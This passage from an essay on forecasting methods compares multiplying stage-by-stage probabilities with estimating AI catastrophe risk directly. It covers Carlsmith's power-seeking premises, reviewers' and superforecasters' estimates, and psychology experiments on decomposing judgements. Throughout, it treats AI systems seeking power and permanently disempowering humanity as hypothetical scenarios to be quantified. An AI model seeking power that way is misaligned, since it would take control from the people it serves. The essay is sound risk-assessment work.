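Carlsmith replied that arguments have a "true conjunctiveness" that a good formulation should bring out. A prediction that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats you requires several unlikely events, and someone who refused to break it down could miss how improbable it was. In his view, no rule about the number of stages can replace judgement about which events must happen and how they are connected. Soares agreed that some arguments are conjunctive and others are not, but he still thought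 that survival was the outcome that needed many things to go right, and so that Carlsmith's estimate was far too low.

### The 2.6% estimate

The argument resumed after Yudkowsky and Soares published their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog reviewed it and estimated the risk from misaligned AI with a chain of five stages. Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, replied at length. Restated as things that go wrong, the blogger's estimates were:

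| Stage, given the earlier ones | Probability |
|---|---|
| Humanity builds AI that could seize power | 0.9 |
| Ordinary training does not align it | 0.3 |
| Better alignment methods also fail | 0.3 |
| Nobody notices and shuts it down in time | 0.4 |
| The AI is able to defeat humanity | 0.8 |
| All five | 2.6% |

The blogger knew about the multiple-stage fallacy and denied committing it. He said that he had conditioned on the failure of the earlier stages, and that human extinction seemed far from guaranteed even after misalignment. He considered Trump's case different because someone who had passed the early stages would very likely pass the rest. He also said that people make the opposite mistake of not multiplying when an argument needs many things to be true.

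Harms answered that saying you have conditioned doesn't show that you did it well, and he thought the review had all three problems on Yudkowsky's list. The table partly supports the complaint about updating. The blogger gave ordinary training a 70% chance of success and then gave better methods the same 70% chance, even though the second estimate assumes that ordinary training has failed, which presumably means alignment is harder than he expected. If the third and fourth probabilities rose to 0.6 each, the total would be 7.8%, three times his answer. But better methods might succeed for reasons unrelated to why ordinary training failed, so how large the update should be is debatable.

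The complaint about moderate probabilities is weaker. If the blogger had moved his estimates a fifth of the way towards one half, his original estimates would have been 1, 0.25, 0.25, 0.375 and 0.875, which multiply to 2.1%. Undoing the adjustment slightly lowers his overall estimate, because three of his five stage probabilities are below one half.

Harms mentioned misuse, a single rogue system in a world of mostly aligned ones, and a gradual loss of human influence as routes that the chain omitted. He acknowledged that the blogger had considered misuse separately and given it 8%. That is about three times the chain's 2.6%, so quoting 2.6% as the total risk from AI would leave out most of the risk that the blogger himself estimated.

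Harms also objected to treating the chance that humanity never builds such AI as reassuring. The book's title is a claim about what happens if someone builds it, and on the blogger's figures that risk is 2.9%. Assuming it is built changes the estimate little here, but a similar assumption could matter a lot for a committee deciding whether labs should take a step. The committee's estimate should assume that the labs take it. Otherwise, the estimated risk would be lower just because the committee was likely to refuse.

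Harms used an example to show that a chain can also produce too much alarm. Suppose someone estimates humanity's chance of surviving advanced AI in each of the next hundred years and, knowing little about any particular year, settles on 99% for each. The chance that AI kills everyone within the century is then 63%. Harms objected that 99% sounds modest for one year but isn't based on any picture of what that year would be like.

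Lawfare's review of the book finds its central claim unproven because three questions remain open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. It would be a mistake to give each question a probability of one half and multiply them to get a risk of 12.5%, because the last question isn't a stage. Earlier events, such as a serious but survivable accident, could change the answers to the other two.

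### What averaging does to these errors

Averaging can cancel errors in different directions, but not a bias that all the labs share. If every lab pulls its estimates a fifth of the way towards one half, the average also moves a fifth of the way towards one half, however many labs there are.

In the original three-lab example, pulling all nine stage estimates in this way raises the result of stage pooling from 2.6% to 4.2%. Bottom-line pooling rises only from 6.4% to 6.8% if each lab still multiplies its own stages. If the labs instead estimated the probability of catastrophe directly and pulled those three figures towards one half, bottom-line pooling would give 15%. Asking for a single overall number therefore doesn't prevent this bias, and the error can be larger without stages than with them. A constant pull of one fifth is too crude to predict what labs would do, because real forecasters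 do sometimes give estimates far below 1%.

Weak updating affects the two methods differently. Unlike stage pooling with equal weights, bottom-line pooling with the linear pool makes the adjustment that the trader finds hard, through the shifting weights described earlier. If Carlsmith is right that the main common factor is whose general view of AI is correct, this favours bottom-line pooling. But the adjustment works only between labs, so it can't correct a lab that updates too little within its own chain.

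The result of stage pooling also depends on whether the questionnaire lists failures or requirements for success. Suppose two labs consider six requirements for a safe outcome and treat anything else as catastrophe. One gives each requirement a probability of 0.95, and the other gives each 0.65. Their overall chances of success are 73.5% and 7.5%, which average 40.5%, so bottom-line pooling puts the risk at 59.5%. Stage pooling gives each requirement 0.8, which leaves a 26% chance of success and a 74% risk. When the labs rank in the same order on every item, stage pooling with the linear pool gives a lower risk than bottom-line pooling if the questionnaire lists failures, and a higher risk if it lists requirements. Bottom-line pooling gives the same risk with either list, as long as each lab's answers are consistent.

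Neither method can account for a route to catastrophe that the questions exclude. If the committee asks three labs only about dangerous capability, misalignment and failed safeguards, their estimates will all leave out misuse, even if one lab considers it the greatest danger. If the committee asks instead for the probability of any catastrophe from the planned step, each lab can include the routes it knows about. A lab that saw a 6% risk from misuse would add two percentage points to the three labs' average, even if the other two had never thought of misuse.

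## Experiments on breaking a probability into parts

Psychologists can test whether people commit the multiple-stage fallacy. Since the early 1970s they have compared how people judge a whole event with how they judge its parts. In several of these experiments people overestimated the probability of the whole event, whereas critics of multiplying worry that people will underestimate it.

### Judging a compound event directly

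In *On the subjective probability of compound events* (1973), the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel asked people to choose between a gamble on a single simple event and a gamble on a series of such events. Their choices suggested that they kept their estimate for the series too close to the probabilities of the individual events. They overestimated the chance that several events would all happen and underestimated the chance that at least one would.

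If people judge AI catastrophe in the same way, a lab that skips the stages will give too high an overall estimate. Lab B in the three-lab example gives its stages 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, which multiply to 1.2%. An intuitive answer that stayed near those three numbers could easily be 5% or 10%.

Critics of multiplying could still be right that the product is too low, and the correct answer could lie between the product and the overall estimate. Gambles also leave out the step that Yudkowsky thinks people get wrong, which is judging how likely each stage would be if the earlier ones had happened. An experimenter can calculate the correct chances in a gamble, but a lab has to guess these probabilities.

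The experiments in *The Subjective Probability of Conjunctions* (Beyth-Marom, 1981) came a little closer to the labs' problem because they used one-off events as well as repeated ones, and included events with causal links between them. Beyth-Marom concluded that people use different strategies in different situations. A committee therefore can't assume that every lab's intuitive estimate is too high by the same factor and correct for it.

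Knowing more about the components may not prevent this error. In *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*, Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013) gave people more experience of the separate events. Their estimates for the combinations then followed the correct values more closely but were still too high. By analogy, a lab that had studied every stage might rank several planned steps correctly by risk and still overestimate the risk of each one, which would be a problem for a committee that has to compare the risk with a fixed limit.

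These experiments give labs a reason to break the risk into stages, but they don't support pooling the estimates stage by stage, because each lab can multiply its own stage estimates before the committee averages the overall results.

### Spelling out the possibilities

People also change their estimates when someone describes the same event in more detail. They tend to give a higher probability to "death from a traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident" than to "death from an accident", although the two phrases mean the same thing. Tversky and Koehler built a theory around this effect, which they called *unpacking*, in *Support Theory* (1994).

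One possible explanation is that people take the longer list as a hint from the researcher. To test this, Tversky and Koehler had people take the last digit of their telephone number and estimate the percentage of couples with that many children. The digit was clearly not a hint, but the estimates for the different family sizes still added up to more than 100%.

In the theory, people attach an amount of support, s, to each description, depending on how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability of A as opposed to B is then

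s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

Suppose "catastrophe" has a support of 1 and "no catastrophe" has a support of 9, so the judged probability of catastrophe is 10%. If listing separate routes to catastrophe raises the support for "catastrophe" to 1.5, the judged probability rises to 14%. If listing ways to avoid catastrophe instead raises the support for "no catastrophe" to 13, the judged probability falls to 7%.

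The three-stage chain is a list of the second kind. It gives three ways to avoid catastrophe (the system might not be dangerous, a dangerous system might not be misaligned, and safeguards might stop a misaligned one) but leaves catastrophe as a single item. On this theory, a lab's overall estimate should be lower if it has just read the chain, even if it doesn't multiply the stage probabilities, and higher if it has just read a list of routes to catastrophe.

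The theory describes how wording changes estimates, but doesn't show which wording makes them more accurate. Because wording can change the answers, a committee using bottom-line pooling should ask every lab the same question, with the same introduction. Otherwise, some of the disagreement among the estimates it averages could come from the wording.

Support theory also implies that a person's probabilities for an event and for its opposite add up to 100%. Idson, Krantz and colleagues found totals both above and below 100% in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*. Asking a lab how likely the step is to be safe may therefore give a different risk estimate from asking how likely it is to end in catastrophe.

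### What people overlook

People can also overlook what a list omits. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) showed people *fault trees*, diagrams that sorted the reasons a car might fail to start into branches. Any one branch can be enough to keep the car from starting. People were quite insensitive to what a tree left out. Adding detail had only small effects overall, but a branch seemed more important to people when the researchers split it into two.

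This weakens an advantage of pooling overall estimates. A lab that estimates the risk of any catastrophe can include misuse, which the three-stage chain leaves out. But if the questionnaire describes misalignment at length and then adds a line for "any other catastrophe", the lab may give that line too low a probability. The committee could list misuse separately, but it would then have to decide how finely to divide it, since more divisions might make misuse seem more likely.

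In a fault tree, the car fails if any branch fails, whereas in a stage chain, the catastrophe requires every stage to occur. Splitting a branch therefore tends to inflate the total, but splitting a stage adds another factor below 1 to the product. The experiment supports the complaint that people forget other routes, but it doesn't test whether they update too little from one stage to the next.

### Answers drawn towards equal shares

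Someone who knows little about a question may start by treating every listed answer as equally likely, and then adjust. Their final estimate depends on how many answers are listed, an effect psychologists call *partition dependence*. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* models this estimate as a mixture of the person's evidence for an answer and a prior belief that all the listed answers are equally likely.

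Someone who has no idea whether the labs' step is safe might split the probability equally among the options presented. If the committee asks whether there will be a catastrophe, they would say 50%. If it lists the chain's four outcomes (no dangerous capability, no misalignment, safeguards succeed, catastrophe), they would give catastrophe 25%. If it asks for three stage estimates and multiplies them, they would say 50% for each stage, and the product would be 12.5%.

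The labs know more than that, but a weaker pull would still matter. The table adds the four-outcome question to the earlier calculation for the three labs, in which every answer moves one fifth of the way towards an equal share and the bottom-line figure starts at 6.4%:

| What each lab estimates | Equal shares alone | Pooled figure after the pull |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe or no catastrophe | 50% | 15% |
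| The chain's four outcomes | 25% | 10% |
| Three stages, which it then multiplies | 12.5% | 6.8% |

Asking each lab for a probability for each stage does the least damage here, but when the stages are likely, it could do more damage than asking for a single overall probability.

The size of the effect also varies. *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, a preregistered replication of a 2003 experiment by Fox and Rottenstreich, supported partition dependence but found that it depended more on context than expected. A fixed correction would therefore be hard to defend, but asking a lab the same question in two formats would at least show whether the format affected its answer.

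### Accuracy with quantities

Researchers testing whether breaking a question down makes answers more accurate have often used quantities from almanacs, because they could look up the right answers.

Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, tested 151 students at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School. They asked half the students direct questions, such as how many packs of Polaroid colour film Americans used in 1970. The other half answered smaller questions about population, family size, camera ownership and film use, and the researchers calculated an estimate from those answers. They measured error by dividing the larger of the estimate and the true value by the smaller, so an error of 5 meant the estimate was either five times the true value or one fifth of it.

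Students given the smaller questions did significantly better in nine of 13 comparisons and worse in only one. Breaking the film question down cut the median error from 21.1 to 2.1 in the first group. In the other two groups, the error fell from 10.2 to 7.0 and from 5.1 to 2.7. Breaking down the easiest question, the number of families in the country, barely helped, as direct answers were already close.

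The hardest question was how many postcards Philadelphia schools had sent in for a radio contest. The answer was 66.5 million. Even with the smaller questions, the median error was above 140. The original paper misprinted the answer as 66.5 billion, and other papers repeated the misprint without question. In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) offered this repetition as evidence of how poorly people grasp very large numbers.

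They suspected that the method helped mainly because it let people avoid such numbers, and tested this with 280 people and ten questions. These are some of the average errors:

| Quantity | Direct question | Smaller questions |
|---|---|---|
| US car accidents per year | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| World wheat production in bushels | 45.7 | 6.9 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 7.8 | 11.0 |
| Bank failures in 1993 | 10.5 | 19.5 |
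| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 4.9 | 46.8 |

Answering the smaller questions made estimates more accurate for five of the six quantities above a million, but less accurate for three of the four below 5,000. To estimate Argentine immigration, people had to estimate the US population, which they often got wrong by a factor of about two, and the other parts were no easier than the original question.

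Before presenting any results, MacGregor and Armstrong set out three conditions that should help the method succeed: the whole is hard to estimate, the parts are easier, and errors in the parts are not strongly positively correlated. If two estimates are each 20% too high, for example, their product is 44% too high. The probability of an AI catastrophe meets the first condition. Dangerous capabilities may be easier to estimate because a lab can test for them, but the chance that safeguards fail against a system that doesn't exist yet may be no easier to judge than the whole risk. The third condition is doubtful because misjudging a common factor, such as the difficulty of alignment, could skew the estimates for several stages in the same direction.

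It is also unclear whether the labs' question is extreme enough. MacGregor and Armstrong expected very small numbers, such as one in 10 million, to cause the same trouble as very large ones, but none of their ten questions had such a small answer. A risk of 6% isn't extreme in this sense. Multiplying is easier to justify for an engineer estimating a one-in-a-million failure, who may also have records for each part.

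The largest gains from breaking an estimate into parts can't carry over to probabilities. A student can underestimate the number of car accidents a hundredfold, but a lab that says 0.5 when the right answer is 0.9 is off by less than a factor of two.

Henrion, Fischer and Mullin (1993), in *Divide and conquer?*, found that even for quantities, working from parts did not significantly improve people's middle estimates or their judgment of their own uncertainty. They tested both by asking for a range of values with a probability attached to each. People who answered directly tended to estimate too low, and those who worked from parts tended to estimate too high.

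According to MacGregor and Armstrong, the people in that experiment said the parts were easier to estimate than the whole. A lab's staff might likewise feel more comfortable with stage estimates without being any more accurate. In MacGregor and Armstrong's own experiment, people who answered directly expected 39% of their answers to fall within 10% of the truth, but only 11% did. For people given smaller questions, the figures were 33% and 9%.

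Henrion and colleagues also compared parts the experimenters chose with parts the participants chose, and found no difference in accuracy. Armstrong and colleagues found no significant difference either, in a much smaller trial with 22 people. These results slightly favour bottom-line pooling, which lets each lab divide the problem as suits its staff. Stage pooling requires every lab to use the same stages, and these experiments provide no evidence that shared stages would produce better estimates.

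### Accuracy with probabilities

The best evidence for breaking down a probability comes from a method that works differently from the three-stage chain. In *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities*, graduate business students answered 32 general knowledge questions in two experiments. With the conditioned method, they considered a related event and estimated probabilities with and without it. The researchers then combined these:

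P(A) = P(B) × P(A | B) + P(not B) × P(A | not B).

These estimates were more accurate than direct ones. They were also more reliable, meaning that people gave more similar answers when they retook the questionnaire.

A lab could use this method to reach its overall estimate, with "alignment is hard" as event B. In the earlier common-factor example, the risk is 72.9% if alignment is hard and 0.1% if it is easy. With even odds between the two, the formula gives 36.5%, and nobody has to update from one stage to the next. The two cases cover every possibility, so the method leaves out no route to catastrophe as long as the estimate for each case includes every route.

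A forecaster could add more cases, such as "alignment is moderately hard". *Choosing the number of conditioning events in judgemental forecasting* (1997) studies how much this improves the precision of estimates of quantities. The improvement depends on how informative the cases are and how precisely the forecaster can estimate the answer within each. Ten narrow cases would help little if she had to guess wildly in all of them.

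There is much less evidence about multiplying the probabilities of yes-or-no events. The forum post *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition* relies on a 2006 review by Lawrence and colleagues, which found only a few comparisons between forecasts made in parts and as a whole. The successes the review describes mostly involved business-style data. In one, people forecast better when they estimated a trend and a seasonal pattern separately. The post gives this little weight because it is so unlike multiplying probabilities. Its title was changed after a reader pointed out that the evidence against the method was just as weak.

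The review also warned that breaking a forecast down can reduce accuracy if the parts are more complex or less familiar than the whole, or if people tire of answering. The safeguards stage may well be less familiar than the whole.

The post suggested a small experiment in which four forecasters would make 70 forecasts between them, choosing at random whether to break each one down. At 20 minutes per forecast, this would take an average of less than six hours each. The experiment would be useful for ordinary forecasting, but it would provide little evidence about risks as low as the labs'. If every question had a risk like the one in the three-lab example, a method that gave 2.6% would predict about two events in 70, and a method that gave 6.4% would predict four or five. Chance could easily produce a difference of that size.

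A larger experiment would solve that problem but not the lack of feedback. Forecasters can learn from short-term questions whether their conditional estimates tend to be too low, and then adjust them. A lab's staff can't get that feedback on AI catastrophe, so good results on short-term questions might not show how well they would estimate its probability.

### Random error in the parts

Even people with no consistent bias give somewhat different answers from one day to the next. In *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition*, Ravinder, Kleinmuntz and Dyer derived an expression for the resulting random error in an estimate combined from parts, based on the characteristics of those parts. They then compared this error with the error in a direct estimate.

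A simpler calculation, which is not theirs, shows the trade-off. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its parts. If the error in the logarithm of each of k stage estimates has a standard deviation of s, and the errors of any two stages have a correlation of r, the error in the logarithm of the product has a standard deviation of

s × √(k(1 + (k − 1)r)).

If the typical error at each of three stages is s on a log scale, the typical error of their product is 1.7s when the errors are independent, 2.4s when their correlation is 0.5, and 3s when they always move together. If a lab's direct estimate is typically wrong by a factor of 3, multiplying the stages is more precise only if the typical error at each stage is below a factor of 1.9, 1.6 or 1.4 in those three cases. The parts therefore have to be much easier to estimate than the whole, and easier still if one mood or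 assumption affects them all.

Random error is also the best argument for stage pooling. Suppose two stages have correct probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2, so the correct risk is 6%. A lab estimates 0.5 and 0.3 on a pessimistic day, and 0.1 and 0.1 on an optimistic day. Its stage estimates are right on average, but their products are 15% and 1%, which average 8%. If three such labs have unrelated moods, bottom-line pooling gives 8% on average, while stage pooling gives 6.7%. With more labs, stage pooling gets closer to the correct 6%, while bottom-line pooling stays at 8%.

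Averaging the labs' estimates at each stage lets one lab's pessimism offset another's optimism before multiplying the stages magnifies it. A committee that believed lab A's high numbers reflected a passing mood would therefore have good reason to prefer the 2.6% that stage pooling gives in the three-lab example.

It could check by asking the labs again some weeks later, without showing them their earlier answers. If a different lab gave the highest numbers the second time, much of the disagreement would be noise. If lab A again gave the highest number at every stage, noise would look like a weak explanation, though lab A could still be consistently wrong.

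## Forecasters who gave both kinds of estimate for AI

Individual forecasters have published stage estimates that a committee could pool, though rival labs don't seem to have. The forecasters' estimates date from 2021 to 2023, so they don't reflect what AI systems have done since, and none is a lab's official view. But a committee can still use them to run both methods on real people's opinions.

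### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known chain is in Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). It concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power (such as science, strategy or persuasion), make and carry out plans, and understand what they could do with more power. These are labelled "advanced systems" in the table, which gives his probability for each premise if all the earlier ones are true.

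| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| Timelines: advanced systems become possible and affordable by 2070 | 65% |
| Incentives: there are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% |
| Alignment difficulty: safe versions are much harder to build than versions that would seek power in unintended ways but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| High-impact failures: some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
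| Disempowerment: this grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| Catastrophe: the loss of power drastically reduces the value of humanity's future | 95% |
| All six | 5% |

Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two to cover power-seeking scenarios that don't fit every premise. He called the numbers unstable. His central estimate varied between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood, and when he tried low and high values for the premises, the resulting probability ranged from about 1% to 40%.

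He also wrote a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to 4.6%. That is no higher than his total from six premises, as it should have been if splitting the argument into six had lowered his estimate. This is a weak test, because he had tried to keep his numbers consistent across the versions and was used to thinking in terms of the original six.

In May 2022 he raised his total to more than 10%, apparently without publishing new numbers for the premises. Raising each of the first five by a seventh, for example from 40% to 46%, would have been enough. A panel comparing stage estimates might hardly notice changes of that size, though together they double the risk. The panel also couldn't have used his new total in stage pooling without knowing which stages had changed.

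### Ten people's estimates

Open Philanthropy, the foundation where Carlsmith worked, asked other people to review his report and give their own probabilities. Nine of the twelve reviewers in its public table gave a number for every premise, which makes ten complete sets including Carlsmith's. The "Product" column shows each person's six estimates multiplied together, and the last column shows the overall probability that person stated.

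| | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Product | Stated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 44% | 65% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 11% | 12% |
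| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% | 30% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% | 9% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% | 0.00002% |
| Anonymous 1 | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2.3% | 2% |
| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% | 5% |

Pooling the products gives the bottom-line figures below, and pooling each column before multiplying gives the stage figures:

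| Averaging rule | Bottom-line pooling | Stage pooling |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 10.6% | 5.6% |
| Median | 4.3% | 8.9% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.5% | 4.7% |
| Geometric mean of probabilities | 1.4% | 1.4% |

Compared with pooling the overall estimates, pooling the probabilities for each stage gives about half the figure with the arithmetic mean, twice the figure with the median and three times the figure with the geometric mean of odds. The direction of the difference was guaranteed only for the geometric mean of odds.

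The averaging rule matters more than the order of operations in this group. Pooling the products gives anything from 1.4% to 10.6%, depending on the rule. With a limit of 5%, both methods would lead to blocking the step under the arithmetic mean and allowing it under the geometric mean of odds. The two methods would lead to different decisions only under the median.

The arithmetic mean of the stated totals is 12.7%, about two percentage points higher than the mean of the products. Kokotajlo accounts for almost all of that difference.

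The other nine totals match the products apart from small differences that look like rounding. Those nine people may have estimated the total risk separately and then adjusted their numbers to agree, but it seems more likely that most of them just multiplied. The match is therefore only weak evidence that an intuitive estimate of the total would equal the product.

Asking for totals has the practical advantage that incomplete reviews can still be counted. David Wallace gave no probability for the last premise, an anonymous computer scientist left gaps, and Nate Soares merged several premises. Stage pooling has no straightforward way to include their reviews, but all three stated a total. Including those totals, with Soares's "more than 77%" counted as 77%, raises the mean from 12.7% to about 16%.

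### The most worried and least worried reviewers

David Thorstad, a philosopher, gave alignment difficulty a probability of one in 1,000 and disempowerment one in 200. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, gave all six premises at least 75%. Leaving out either of them changes the results a good deal:

| | All ten | Without Thorstad | Without Kokotajlo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean, bottom-line pooling | 10.6% | 11.8% | 6.9% |
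| Arithmetic mean, stage pooling | 5.6% | 7.5% | 4.2% |
| Geometric mean of odds, bottom-line pooling | 1.5% | 5.1% | 1.0% |
| Geometric mean of odds, stage pooling | 4.7% | 9.6% | 2.9% |

Kokotajlo's product accounts for 4.4 of the 10.6 percentage points in the first row, and Thorstad's for almost none. If Thorstad's product were 1% instead of 0.00002%, the mean in that row would be 10.7% instead of 10.6%. The geometric mean of odds would rise from 1.5% to 4.4%, because it is sensitive to the ratio between two small probabilities even when both are close to zero.

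That sensitivity would be useful if people could tell a risk of one in 100 from a risk of one in five million. Thorstad's total depends mostly on his two very low stage estimates, which he gave after asking for a stronger positive argument that advanced systems would tend to seek power. His doubts may well be right, but it is hard to see how anyone could know that the chance of disempowerment was one in 200 rather than one in 20, and using one in 20 would multiply his total by ten.

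Kokotajlo's stated total of 65% is well above the 44% he gets by multiplying his probabilities for the premises. The table's heading allowed totals that did not come from the premises. Among his objections, the table listed worries about the multiple-stage fallacy and an argument for giving some deference to pessimists. He apparently didn't trust the multiplication to represent his view.

If he kept 77% for timelines, his other five premises would need to average about 97%, instead of 89%, to produce 65%. Someone who thinks civilisation would respond badly to almost any warning might find the higher figures reasonable after the first few stages had gone wrong. The extra 21 percentage points could also include routes to catastrophe that the six premises leave out. Readers can't distinguish between these explanations using the two numbers alone.

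Eli Lifland gave separate totals for the catastrophe Carlsmith described (30%, which matches the product of Lifland's stage estimates) and for any existential catastrophe that AI helped to cause (35–40%). A committee could ask labs for the same two totals, so that it wouldn't mistake an unexplained gap between a lab's total and the product of its stage estimates for risk from another route to catastrophe.

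### Which stages create the gap

With the arithmetic mean, the two methods stay close for the first few premises:

| Premises included | Multiply first, then average | Average first, then multiply |
|---|---|---|
| First two | 40.9% | 42.6% |
| First three | 24.1% | 21.7% |
| First four | 15.9% | 12.7% |
| First five | 11.3% | 6.6% |
| All six | 10.6% | 5.6% |

For timelines and incentives, averaging the forecasters' probabilities for each stage before multiplying even gives the higher number. This is because Thorstad and the first anonymous reviewer expected advanced systems fairly soon but doubted the incentives to build them, while Leopold Aschenbrenner and Ben Garfinkel were less confident about the timeline and more confident about the incentives.

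Most of the gap comes from the disempowerment premise. The ten people's average probability for that premise is 52% with equal weights. The linear pool instead weights each person by the probability they gave to the first four premises all holding. This gives Kokotajlo 29% of the weight and Lifland 25%, and raises the average to 71%. The average rises because the reviewers who most expected serious failures also thought humanity would be least able to recover from them.

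That may reflect a general view of AI. On a log-odds scale, 10 of the 15 pairs of premises have a positive correlation across the ten people. The strongest correlation, 0.93, is between alignment difficulty and disempowerment, and it is still 0.80 without Thorstad. An online analysis of nearly the same reviews also highlighted this pair, suggesting that people who expect sudden changes in AI capabilities will think both that alignment is hard and that a takeover could happen quickly.

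The author also ran a significance test on the number of positive correlations, but told readers to put almost no trust in the result. The correlations are not independent, and there were only about a dozen reviewers, chosen by Open Philanthropy rather than at random. The pattern is good evidence about why this group's two pooled numbers differ, but much weaker evidence that AI forecasters in general think this way.

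### Good Judgment's superforecasters

Good Judgment, a forecasting company, asked 21 *superforecasters* to review Carlsmith's argument. Superforecasters are people with unusually good records on questions that resolve within a few years. The 21 first worked alone and later discussed their forecasts on a shared platform, where other superforecasters added judgements. The final figures are from May 2023.

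| | Median, working alone | Median, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 67.5% | 80% |
| Incentives | 85% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 50% | 58% |
| High-impact failures | 30% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 13.5% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 76.5% | 40% |
| Product of the stage medians | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Median total | 0.3% | 1% |

In the final round, the median overall estimate was about five times the product of the stage medians. In the first round, the product was about three times the median overall estimate. Someone who saw only one round could easily draw the wrong general conclusion about which method gives the higher median-based figure. Some forecasters left questions blank and others joined later, so part of the reversal may come from differences in who answered.

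The superforecasters in the final round thought the first three premises were more likely than Carlsmith did, and the last three much less likely. Their total was therefore low because they were confident that people would contain the damage, not because they doubted that AI would become powerful or hard to align. Their median for the last premise, that losing power to AI would be a catastrophe, was 40%. Whether that premise is true is largely an ethical question, and a good record of predicting elections or wars gives little reason to defer to someone on it. If a committee decided that permanent disempowerment was itself the outcome to avoid, it would drop the premise, and the product of the medians would rise from 0.2% to 0.5%.

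The superforecasters also answered a question that didn't use the chain. Their median estimate was a 6% chance of existential catastrophe from out-of-control artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2200, assuming that AGI arrived by 2070. Their median estimate for AGI by 2070 was 40%, and multiplying the two gives 2.4%. This result is compatible with the 1% figure because it allows another 130 years for the catastrophe to happen.

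Their survey also included a direct question about the multiple-stage fallacy. Respondents were asked whether multiplying their six probabilities gave a significantly different answer from estimating the total directly, and in which direction. This is close to what a committee would most like to know, but Carlsmith's summary of the project doesn't tally the replies. The gap between 1% and 0.2% can't replace a tally, because medians can differ that much even if every person's total equals the product of their own six probabilities.

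### Froolow's survey

In 2022 a health economist who writes online as Froolow surveyed 42 people from websites where readers often discuss AI risk. The results appeared in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay best known for its estimate of a 1.6% risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI.

The survey adapted Carlsmith's premises. It assumed that someone had already invented AGI, set no deadline for the catastrophe, and added a stage in which nobody deliberately uses the AGI to cause one. Each person estimated the stages and, separately, the total. These are the averages, using the geometric mean of odds, for the whole group and for the 14 people who described themselves as at least marginally expert:

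| | Everyone | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Aligned systems much harder to build | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately directs AGI towards catastrophe | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| AGI gets the power to do a lot of damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| It permanently disempowers humanity | 57.0% | 75.9% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| Product of the six averages | 18.7% | 29.6% |
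| Average of the directly stated totals | 23.2% | 39.1% |

Froolow got from 18.7% to 1.6% by borrowing a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used to estimate how likely humanity is to be alone in the universe. A simulation picked one answer at random for each stage, multiplied them, and repeated this 5,000 times. A single simulated forecast could therefore take each stage from a different person, combining, for example, a pessimist's view of alignment with an optimist's view of disempowerment.

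Just over half of the simulated forecasts were below 3%, while about one in 20 was 50% or higher. Froolow argued that this happens because high and low answers do not cancel out when multiplied. Four stages at 60% and a fifth at 10% give 1.3%, and even a sixth stage at 100% would not raise that number. Six draws from a group that disagrees widely are quite likely to include at least one low answer.

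The arithmetic mean of the simulated forecasts was about 9.7%. Because the simulation drew each stage independently, stage pooling with the arithmetic mean would give the same result, apart from sampling error. The 1.6% is the geometric mean of odds across the simulated forecasts. Most of those forecasts combined stage estimates in ways that none of the 42 people had, so the 1.6% is neither a bottom-line pool of their forecasts nor a stage pool.

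### What critics said about the simulation

One commenter objected to pooling different people's estimates for each stage, using two imaginary forecasters. Aida gives each of six stages 10%, so her overall probability is one in a million. Bjorn gives each 99%, so his is 94%. The commenter thought such people probably saw the world differently, and that if Bjorn turned out to be wrong about the first stage, we should trust him less about the rest.

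The commenter contrasted 47%, the average of the two totals, with 0.4%, which comes from pooling the totals by the geometric mean of odds rather than from mixing the stages. Averaging each stage before multiplying gives 2.6% with the arithmetic mean and 21% with the geometric mean of odds. Objecting to mixing forecasters is separate from objecting to the averaging rule, and the commenter later accepted that the argument worked better against mixing forecasters.

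Another commenter proposed checking how much the mixing mattered by multiplying each respondent's own answers and comparing the results with the simulation. Froolow did this:

| | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's own product | 17.3% | 2.3% |
| Simulated forecasts that mix people | about 9.7% | 1.6% |

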